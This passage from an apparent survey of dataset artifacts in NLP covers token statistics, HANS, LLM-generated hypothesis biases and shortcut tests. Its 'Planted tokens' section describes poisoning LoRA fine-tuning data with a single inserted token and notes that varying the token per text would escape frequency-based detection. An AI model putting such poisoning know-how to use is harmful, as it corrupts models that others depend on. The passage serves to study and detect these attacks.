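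Having many people with different habits write the examples can help, because one person's preferences tend to cancel out another's. Habits that everyone shares, for example from reading the same instructions, do not cancel out.

### The z-test

The test asks whether the observed proportion p̂ is too far from the balanced proportion p₀ to be an accident:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The denominator is the standard deviation that p̂ would have if the token were unrelated to the label. For SNLI, with its three labels, p₀ is 1/3. The common token from the PMI example has

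z = (0.444 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 900) ≈ 7.1,

and the rare token has

z = (0.667 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 9) ≈ 2.1.

So the test reverses the order that unsmoothed PMI gives, without an arbitrary constant.

A z of 2.1 would pass the usual 5% threshold if someone had tested only that token. But SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and even at a 1% threshold about 280 of them would pass by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.01/28,000, or about 4 in 10 million, which corresponds to a z of about 5. Of the two tokens, only the common one still passes.

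The proportion that a token needs depends on how often it occurs. With 100 occurrences, about 57% must have the same label. With 1,000 it is about 41%, and with 10,000 about 36%, barely more than a third. By this formula, a token that occurs fewer than 13 times can never pass, even if it always has the same label. (The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for such small counts, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same limit.)

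In SNLI, very many words pass the test. Many are common words that lean only slightly toward one label, which a PMI analysis would leave out. For entailment, "there" has the highest z and "near" the fifth highest.

### What affects the result

Removing stop words, the very common words that many text-processing programs discard, can exclude strong cues from the test. *No More Distractions* (2024) removes them before computing z for the tokens in SNLI's premises and hypotheses, then takes each token's highest z across the three labels. Lists of stop words usually include "for", "to" and "there", which have the highest z for neutral and entailment in *Competency Problems*.

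Both papers also count words in the premises, which probably makes the cues look weaker than they are. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption, so a word's occurrences in premises are split about equally among the three labels, and counting them pulls the word's proportion for any label toward a third.

The balanced proportion, p₀, also has to match the dataset's overall label proportion. In BoolQ, about 62% of the answers are "yes". A question word that is unrelated to the answer and occurs 1,000 times would have a p̂ of about 0.62, which gives a z of about 7.6 if p₀ is set to 0.5. *Competency Problems* reports that many words in a set of BoolQ questions lean toward "yes" relative to 0.5. Part of this lean may come from the overall surplus of "yes" answers rather than from the words themselves.

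The test can also check whether editing a dataset removes its cues. Researchers had edited the same BoolQ questions by hand and recorded the new answers, and after the edits almost no word was significantly out of balance. Similar edits to IMDB reviews made no visible difference. Gardner and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often the edits changed the label. Under some strong assumptions, they prove that editing a biased dataset restores the balance if the label changes about half the time. In BoolQ, the median rate across words was 43%. In IMDB, the edits always changed the label, so a word that had leaned toward praise could lean toward criticism afterwards.

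A cue can have a high z without being spurious. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun, and one of the clearest results was for "have" with "of". The phrase nearly always belongs to the noun in this case, because English hardly allows "of" to attach to "have". They say this is not an artifact, although their general claim covers simple correlations of this kind.

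The tests helped only modestly on the IMDB reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found one number that could be a rating among the five tokens with the highest PMI and none among the five with the highest z, although ratings did appear in the top ten. Ordinary words of praise and blame presumably took the other places. For the tweets, both methods ranked "is", "the", "trash" and the full stop highly. For both datasets, someone still had to go through the list and decide which tokens were spurious.

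### Log-frequency mutual information

Another way to combine strength and frequency is local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies the PMI of a word and a label by the number of times they occur together. The trouble is that very common words dominate the ranking. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* proposes log-frequency LMI, which multiplies by the logarithm of that number instead:

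log-frequency LMI = log count(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

The paper applies both versions to pairs of neighbouring words in SNLI. The table shows three of these pairs for the label "contradiction". The z-scores, and the log-frequency score for "in the", can be calculated from the paper's counts.

| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | LMI | Log-frequency LMI | z |
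|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1,962 | 8.26 | 60 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 3,097 | 7.75 | 68 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |

Plain LMI ranks "in the" first among word pairs. The log-frequency version ranks "nobody is" first, and its top fifteen also include "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no", which plain LMI leaves out. The z-test already ranks "in the" below the other two pairs, so the log-frequency version mostly corrects a weakness of LMI. It is more useful for ranking than for testing, because thousands of harmless-looking phrases can pass a threshold of 5 in a dataset as large as SNLI, and a short list of suspect phrases requires a score that favours strong cues.

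The paper also built a test around its highest-ranked pairs. A language model rewrote the premise of an example so that the correct label changed, while the hypothesis with the suspicious words stayed the same. Before any extra training, the ELECTRA-Small model got both versions right in 63.5% of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples was 89.4%, so it should get both right in about 80% of cases if its errors are independent. A shortfall is expected if the model relied on the suspicious words, though some of it may come from the rewritten premises being harder. Additional training on rewritten examples raised the score to 81.0%.

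### Whether models absorb the words

A word's z-score describes the dataset, and a model trained on that data may or may not use the word. Gardner and colleagues tested this with two successors of BERT: ALBERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller dataset also labeled for whether one text entails another. Among words that occur at least 20 times, they chose the 50 with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label.

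On SNLI, the average probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for high-z words than for low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE it was only 2.2 points for entailment, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much data. So the models had learned correlations between individual words and labels, including weak correlations for common words. Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

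These experiments, like the ones on film reviews and tweets, used models from the BERT era, roughly 2018 to 2021, and their percentages do not carry over to current systems. Surface cues still affect current systems in some tasks. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six frontier language models to find passages in 50 news articles that exploit readers' cognitive biases. The models over-reported the three kinds of passage with the easiest surface cues. For example, they reported misleading appeals to authority in 30 articles on average, while trained annotators found them in 19. Most of the passages the models marked for these three kinds were false alarms, but they contained the typical cue far more often than random text did. The models were given only a few labelled examples in the prompt and no training set, so they did not pick up this artifact in fine-tuning.

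### Hypotheses written by language models

Many researchers now have language models write their training data, but this does not get rid of the kind of cues that crowd workers leave. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models a third of SNLI's training premises and the instructions its crowd workers had received. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on the results: a fine-tuned BERT model and Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words.

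| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes accuracy | BERT accuracy | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's examples had the most accurate labels but were also the easiest to label without the premise, so checking each example for correctness would not have revealed the problem.

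The cause is repetition. When asked to contradict a caption, GPT-4 often wrote that the people were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral also often used "sitting on a bench". In Mistral's data, "There" with a capital letter occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailed hypotheses, which gives a z of about 180. "Nobody", one of the best-known cues in SNLI, has a z of about 31 in the sample that Proebsting and Poliak used for comparison.

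The models shared some of the crowd workers' habits, such as using "person" and "outdoors" for entailment, and "sleeping" and "cat" for contradiction. The BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's own. Several of the words that give away the label, including "There", "catch" and "couch", appear in the instructions' example about two dogs, which probably primed the human workers too.

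Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, also measured how few words a classifier needs. Using the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes exceeded 60% accuracy on the data from each of the three models, while on SNLI ten words barely improved on always choosing the most common label. They used one prompt, models from 2023 and no filtering, so a more careful process might produce better data. They cite earlier research in which models trained on data with such cues still used the premise, and they leave open how much harm the cues do.

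Researchers still use hypothesis-only checks on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 77 to 88 for two language models given both sentences and 21 to 29 for the same models given only the hypothesis. It compares the lower scores with a chance level of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, a model that gave every example the same label would be right a third of the time but have an F1 score of only about 17, averaged over the three labels, so a score in the twenties need not be worse than guessing. The check can also miss artifacts that the model has had little opportunity to learn. For example, GPT-4 often mentions swimming pools in the hypotheses it writes, a pattern that a model can easily exploit after training on thousands of them but would struggle to guess otherwise.

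### Planted tokens

Someone can also insert a single-token cue into the data on purpose. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied this in large language models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They inserted tokens into the training texts of one class and observed how the models' predictions changed.

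In one experiment in *LoRA Users Beware*, the planted token was a date. The base model put 14,003 of the 25,000 texts in one class and 10,997 in the other. After fine-tuning with the date planted in the first class, the model put 24,686 texts in that class. With the date planted in the second class, it put 24,488 in the second. Mateos Salles found that a higher rank, which means LoRA adds more weights, made models rely more on the planted tokens when the corruption was light but less when it was heavy. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* extends the experiments to three families of language models and four datasets, including IMDB, and notes that such tokens may come from accidents of data collection as well as from attacks.

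These results show that the problem did not end with BERT. Counting should work very well here if the planted token is always the same. A date that occurs in thousands of texts from one class and none from the other would have a very large z. But if an attacker put a different date in each text, no single date would occur often enough for the test to flag it. Someone would have to suspect dates in advance and count the texts that contain any date.

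### Counting something other than tokens

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used PMI and the z-test only for granular artifacts because, they argued, correlations between individual features and labels cannot reveal abstract ones. This is true when the features are tokens, but both statistics can be calculated for any feature that a program can compute.

In the invented data about cats and dogs, "cat" and "dog" both have a z of 0. The feature "both sentences contain the same animal" is present in 100 pairs, 90 of which are entailments, so

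z = (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 100) = 8.

With only three features to test, the corrected threshold at the 1% level is below 3.

Gururangan and colleagues made a similar count on real data. For each sentence pair in SNLI, they checked whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, in any order, which is a feature that could not be found by listing the dataset's vocabulary. The premise did so for 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses and only 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses that pass this check are entailments, a proportion as high as that for almost any single word.

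## Lexical overlap and other abstract cues, and the test sets that expose them

A hypothesis whose words all appear in its premise is nearly always entailed in SNLI, and usually in MNLI too. Overlap is therefore a useful cue for a model trained on such data. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models use it. In all 30,000 HANS pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half of the pairs are entailments.

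### Three nested heuristics

HANS targets three rules that a model might follow. Each is a special case of the one before it.

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
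- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

All three conclusions are wrong, but the rules often give the right answer. For example, "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" does entail "Tourists helped the lawyer". All three rules rely on abstract features, since a program could apply the first two without containing any English words and the third with only a parser.

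McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI's training data that support or contradict each rule. The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second crude rule, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction. The other 128 include pairs that require grammar, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", but those 128 make up only about one in 3,000 training pairs.

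Pairs with complete overlap, whether they support or contradict the rule, make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's training data. Models presumably learn the rule partly from the many pairs with partial overlap, which also tend to be entailments.

### Holding the cue fixed and varying the label

In an ordinary test set, high word overlap usually occurs with entailment, so a model that uses the sentences' meaning and a model that only compares their words usually give the same answers. A diagnostic test set distinguishes the two by keeping the cue in every example and varying the label. On HANS, a model that relied only on overlap would get every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so entailed and non-entailed pairs need separate scores.

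A granular cue is often easier to test than an abstract one. A researcher can delete the rating from a film review and see whether the prediction changes. Overlap is harder to remove, because replacing the shared words usually changes what the sentences mean. McCoy and colleagues describe a method from Aakanksha Naik and colleagues, who added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses to lower the overlap without changing the correct label. But such an odd phrase may cause errors whether or not the model relies on overlap.

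McCoy and colleagues wrote new pairs from templates instead. One template for the subsequence rule pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each rule has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, and each template produced 1,000 pairs. To test the rules separately, the lexical overlap pairs never have a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise, and the subsequence pairs never have one that is a constituent of it.

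Two controls rule out simpler explanations for a model's answers. First, every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as absurd without using the premise. Second, when a pair depends on how a particular verb works, that verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the pair requires. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can learn this only if its training data includes "believed" followed by a clause.

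HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a pair is neutral or contradictory. For example, if "The actor was helped by the judge" is true, the actor may or may not also have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

### Scores on HANS

The table gives accuracy in percent for four models trained on MNLI, with HANS scores in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT is the only one with large-scale pretraining.

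| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, where the rule is right | HANS, where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99, 100, 97 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98, 100, 99 | 1, 2, 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96, 96, 93 | 2, 6, 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95, 99, 98 | 16, 4, 16 |

Nine of the twelve scores in the last column are below 10%, close to what a model would get by following only the rules.

BERT's scores varied widely between templates. It correctly rejected 39% of the inferences that misread a conjunction, such as from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object, such as from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge". Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced". So BERT had learned some exceptions to the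 overlap rule without learning the grammar that explains them.

This does not seem to be because BERT can't tell a subject from an object. Yoav Goldberg found that the same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI did not teach BERT how the distinction matters for inference. A model's design also has some effect, since SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on subsequences and constituents after training on the same data.

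HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. The 95 crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for workers from the same website on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the HANS crowd workers scored almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on the others (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why nearly all the models' errors were non-entailed pairs labeled as entailed.

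### Training on similar examples

McCoy and colleagues tested whether more varied data would help by adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, which increased the training data by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). DA still got only 26% of the misleading overlap pairs right because it cannot use word order.

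BERT might simply have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training without some kinds of pair and tested BERT on the kinds left out.

| Kind of pair left out | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI | BERT trained on MNLI and other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
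| Misleading conjunctions | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Valid passives | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows suggest that BERT learned something more general than the templates, but the last row shows the opposite. With the valid passives left out, the only passives among the added pairs were non-entailments, so BERT probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. The extra data replaced one abstract shortcut with another, much as deleting contradictions that contain "no" would make "no" a cue for the other labels.

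The benefit also carried over only partly to a test by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, in which the premise compares two things and the hypothesis swaps them. On pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Unfamiliar grammar as an explanation

To change a pair's label while keeping all the shared words, a test writer has to change something else, such as the word order or an adverb, and the model must then process that change correctly too. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that a low score on HANS may therefore partly reflect constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences with "probably". They compared HANS with a second test made from ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis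 words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI pairs, entailment | MNLI pairs, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large's scores on the two labels differ by 44 points on HANS and by 3.5 points on the MNLI pairs. A researcher would conclude that the model depends heavily on lexical overlap if they used only HANS, and that it hardly does if they used only the MNLI pairs.

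The MNLI pairs probably understate the problem. They come from the same source as the training data, so other cues can reveal the label. About half of the fully overlapping non-entailments in MNLI's training set have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis. If the test pairs are similar, a model could get many of them right with a crude rule about negation. The 80% limit also allows the hypothesis to contain a new word that reveals the answer.

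Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. A model confused by passives should sometimes reject valid ones, but BERT accepted them all. Both tests can plausibly be read as showing that models rely on overlap when they fail to work out the grammar, and that this seldom happens on ordinary MNLI pairs. If so, models do rely on overlap, but HANS scores exaggerate how often this causes errors on ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues also question whether a model should ignore overlap at all.

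An experiment in *UNMASK* gives another reason not to treat a HANS score as a pure measure of reliance on overlap. The experiment trained BERT alongside a weaker model that saw only a list of suspected cues, a method meant to make BERT learn less from those cues. On HANS pairs that have full overlap but are not entailments, BERT scored 9.5% after ordinary training, 40.1% when the list held single words with a high PMI, and 54.3% when it held the cues that *UNMASK* had found, some of which compare the two sentences. A single word cannot express overlap, yet listing single words made the score about four times as high, so the method may make a model less dependent on easy patterns in general. The exact figures are uncertain, since the 54.3% score has a spread of about 19 points across three training runs.

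HANS can show that a model behaves as if it follows the overlap rule, but not which training examples led to this behavior. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later used HANS pairs to study that question.

### Newer models

Large language models do much better on HANS than BERT did. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times. The resulting models averaged 52% on HANS and labelled 94.7% of the pairs "entailment". GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples, scored 82%. That is between the crowd workers' and the linguists' scores, but lower than GPT-4o's 91% on MNLI, which has three labels rather than two. If GPT-4o accepted every valid pair, it got about 64% of the misleading ones right.

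A model's HANS score can rise without the model understanding sentences any better. In the same study, Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, and GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment". This improves accuracy on pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, but reduces it on pairs that say the same thing in different words.

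*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports weaker evidence that models rely on overlap. Language models mostly did better on inference pairs with a metaphor than on paraphrased versions of the same pairs, which had less overlap. But scores were also lower on longer sentences, and the study measured overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, which tends to grow with length. The study therefore can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of length.

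Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, on damaged inputs. One kind of damage was to shuffle the words within each sentence. This destroys the information about who did what to whom, but leaves the overlap between the two sentences intact. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model kept:

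R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance).

With three labels, chance is about 33%, so a model whose accuracy fell from 83% to 58% would have an R of 50. After shuffling, the four open-weight models kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. They kept at most 27% on ANLI, a dataset for which workers tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

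The researchers also removed all the nouns. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–70% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. The eighth, Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, kept 43% and 38%, though on only 400 examples per task. Damaged text also pushed some models toward a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, and its R would have been 22 instead of 49 without a correction for this preference.

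The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had language models write new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight models kept more of their accuracy without nouns on the MNLI-style pairs, so memorisation cannot be the main reason they do well without nouns. When the researchers removed function words, such as "not", instead of nouns, the models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without the cues. This suggests that the models used function words in the hypothesis at least as much as overlap. The study is good evidence that current models can exploit surface cues in MNLI, but it does not test the three heuristics in HANS.

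### Reducing overlap in a new dataset

Dataset makers can check for overlap before anyone trains a model. *SEA-NLI* does this with a rule that ignores meaning and labels the hypothesis with the highest overlap as entailment, the middle one as contradiction and the lowest as neutral. The rule measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

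The instructions for generating the pairs forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, but the rule still reached an F1 score of 57.0% on the unfiltered pairs. The makers then removed pairs that either of two classifiers could label correctly: a simple one that gives each word its own weight, and DeBERTa, a stronger language model. On the pairs that passed the first round of filtering, the rule still scored 54.1%. This may be partly because a classifier with a separate weight for each word cannot represent overlap, just as no single word revealed the pattern in the cat and dog data.

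The rule scored only 39.7% on the "hard" set, which consists of pairs that the makers regenerated under stricter instructions. The hard set's different mix of labels could also have affected this score, so the large apparent improvement may not be due to the instructions alone. A similar rule based on length, in which the longest hypothesis is an entailment and the shortest is neutral, scored 51.0% on the unfiltered pairs, 39.0% on the normal set and 54.0% on the hard set. The makers attribute the higher score on the hard set to its large share of entailments.

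The length cue in *SEA-NLI* is also the opposite of the one in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to be the longest. A model that learned the cue from SNLI would often be wrong on *SEA-NLI*.

### Paraphrases and question answering

Overlap is a cue in paraphrase data for much the same reason as in NLI, since two questions with the same meaning usually share words. Friedman and colleagues found this pattern in QQP. The standard diagnostic test is PAWS, which *SkillPoison* (2026), a paper on attacks through poisoned data, still uses as a benchmark. Like HANS, PAWS keeps overlap high for both labels, and BERT fails on it in a similar one-sided way, scoring 32% after training on QQP. Overlap in NLI differs in having a direction, because all the words of a short hypothesis can appear in a long premise, while the two sentences in a paraphrase pair have to match each other.

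Question answering has other abstract cues. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model receives a question and a passage and must mark the words in the passage that answer the question. For each cue, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the cue could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on the second group.

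| Cue | What a model would assume | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | The answer has a certain number of words | 10–17% |
| Word distance | The answer is close to words from the question | 4–12% |
| Entity match | The answer is the first name of the right type, such as a person for "who" | 1–4% |
| Keyword match | The answer shares a rare word with the question | 0.2–4% |
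| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question | 0.1–2% |

Shared words, the simplest form of overlap, mattered least. All the losses are far smaller than those on HANS, partly because the method uses natural questions rather than constructing cases in which the cue points to a wrong answer.

Dividing existing data like this avoids unfamiliar grammar, but the two groups can differ in difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model has more chances to miss a word in a long answer. Some of the drop in score for answer length may therefore not come from a shortcut.

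Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether evaluating models on a different dataset would reveal their reliance on these cues without anyone having to identify the cues first. They ranked the models by their reliance on the cues and by their scores on each of five other datasets, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set, which comes from the same source as the training data, so two of the five other datasets (Natural Questions and SearchQA) revealed less about the cues than an ordinary test did.

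New data is not enough to make a test diagnostic, partly because other datasets can contain the same cues. A model trained on TriviaQA depended on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A diagnostic test has to be built so that the cue no longer predicts the answer.

### Style and topic in misinformation data

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, applied this idea to detectors that classify news and social media posts as true or false. They trained separate classifiers to label each text's style, topic and sentiment. They then selected training examples in which one of these properties was paired with a particular truth label, and test examples in which the pairing was reversed. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size.

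The effect varied widely across the 16 datasets. When style was the cue, the accuracy of a DeBERTa-based detector fell on eight datasets, rose on three and stayed the same on five. When topic was the cue, it fell on twelve, rose on two and stayed the same on two.

| Cue | Dataset | Random training sample | Cue reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Streaming-Misinfo | 97.8% | 14.1% |
| Style | Twitter16 | 88.2% | 41.2% |
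| Style | COCO | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Tianchi | 80.7% | 35.1% |
| Topic | Celebrity | 63.2% | 78.9% |

Reversing a cue that the model relies on should not produce a rise. Some of the test sets may be very small, which would explain round figures such as those for COCO. Selecting texts by style can also change other things about them.

The results show how readily a detector learns to use style or topic when these correlate with the labels in its training data. The researchers created that correlation by choosing the examples, so the results don't show that the original datasets contain such shortcuts. The researchers found that true and false items in those datasets mostly had similar distributions of these properties.

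Wan and colleagues produced a stronger and more uniform effect by having a language model rewrite the texts in a formal or an informal tone. When tone matched the truth label in training and the match was reversed in the test, the DeBERTa detector's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. The accuracy of Mistral and Llama 3 hardly changed, because they were only prompted and had not seen the training data. They also had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 54% and 59% on the original texts.

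Researchers can similarly plant a cue that suggests the answer. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a description of a patient and chooses one of five diagnoses. Some descriptions include an early suggestion of the diagnosis, which was correct in 70% of the training examples that had one. The shortcut is to choose the suggested diagnosis. It works for any disease, so it isn't tied to a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 65.8% of the test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% of the same cases with a misleading one.

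Gao and colleagues then changed the training to reward correct answers under an instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses, and to penalise correct answers under the opposite instruction. This raised the score with misleading suggestions to 45.2%, though the test prompts contained neither instruction. Suggestions in the training data were right 70% of the time, so some reliance on them was reasonable there. It became a mistake because every suggestion in the test was wrong.

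### Question forms and sentence templates

The BoolQ case is harder to interpret than any of these. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", 10% of predictions flipped on rewordings that should have changed none of them, and only 23% flipped on rewordings that should have changed all of them.

The model clearly did not follow the meaning of the questions, but it may not have followed their form either. This form is not associated with either "yes" or "no" in BoolQ, so it gives the model no basis for choosing an answer. The model's answers may instead have depended mostly on the passage and little on the question's wording. A useful control would be to reverse the meaning of questions with other forms. If about 23% of those predictions also flipped, the problem would be a general insensitivity to the question rather than a shortcut based on this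 form.

HANS is more informative because the overlap rule predicts a particular answer for every pair, so a researcher can compare those predictions with the model's errors.

Shaib and colleagues looked for a cue of this more definite kind, a sentence template that goes with a subject area or a task. Such links can arise without human habits. For example, a program built FlanV2, a collection of examples for training models to follow instructions, by inserting the examples for each task into a fixed set of templates. In a controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models had learned to depend on templates like these. They then looked for the same problem in models they had not trained.

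They gave a model the same example in many FlanV2 templates. The templates with which it answered correctly counted as "in-domain" for that example, and the rest as "cross-domain". Then they replaced words in both groups of templates with synonyms. For classifying the sentiment of tweets, three of the four models were much more accurate with the synonyms in-domain than cross-domain:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
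|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

This procedure would produce some gap even if the errors had nothing to do with which task a template usually belongs to. The cross-domain templates are the ones the model had already failed with, and a model that gets a question wrong will probably get it wrong again when words are replaced with synonyms. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided in advance which template went with which subject.

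The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models. Grok 4.7's more even scores on MNLI and ANLI give some reason to think such models might behave differently.

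## Highlighting the input words a model relied on

Feature attribution gives every token in an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's prediction, which a program can display as a highlight. If the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the task, the model may be using a shortcut. This method does not require guessing the cue in advance, whereas HANS and other diagnostic tests can only detect a cue that someone has already thought of.

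But attribution methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to a BERT model's prediction for one sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Someone who suspected that the model associates certain names with praise could not tell from these scores whether they were right.

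### Four ways to score a token

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Let x_i be the embedding of token i, and let f be the model's output for the predicted label, either as a probability or as a logit (the raw number the model converts into a probability).

The simplest method uses the gradient of f with respect to x_i, a list of numbers g_i. Each number in g_i is the rate at which f changes as the matching number in the embedding changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) justifies this method by approximating the model near the input with a linear function, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient. A large number in w, positive or negative, means the output is sensitive to that part of the embedding.

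A highlight needs one score per token, so the list of gradient values must become a single number, such as its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) or its mean. Positive and negative values cancel out in the mean, so a token with the gradient (3, −3) has a mean of 0 but an L2 norm of about 4.2. The L2 norm is never negative, though, so it cannot show whether a token counted for or against the label.

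Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

score_i = g_i · x_i.

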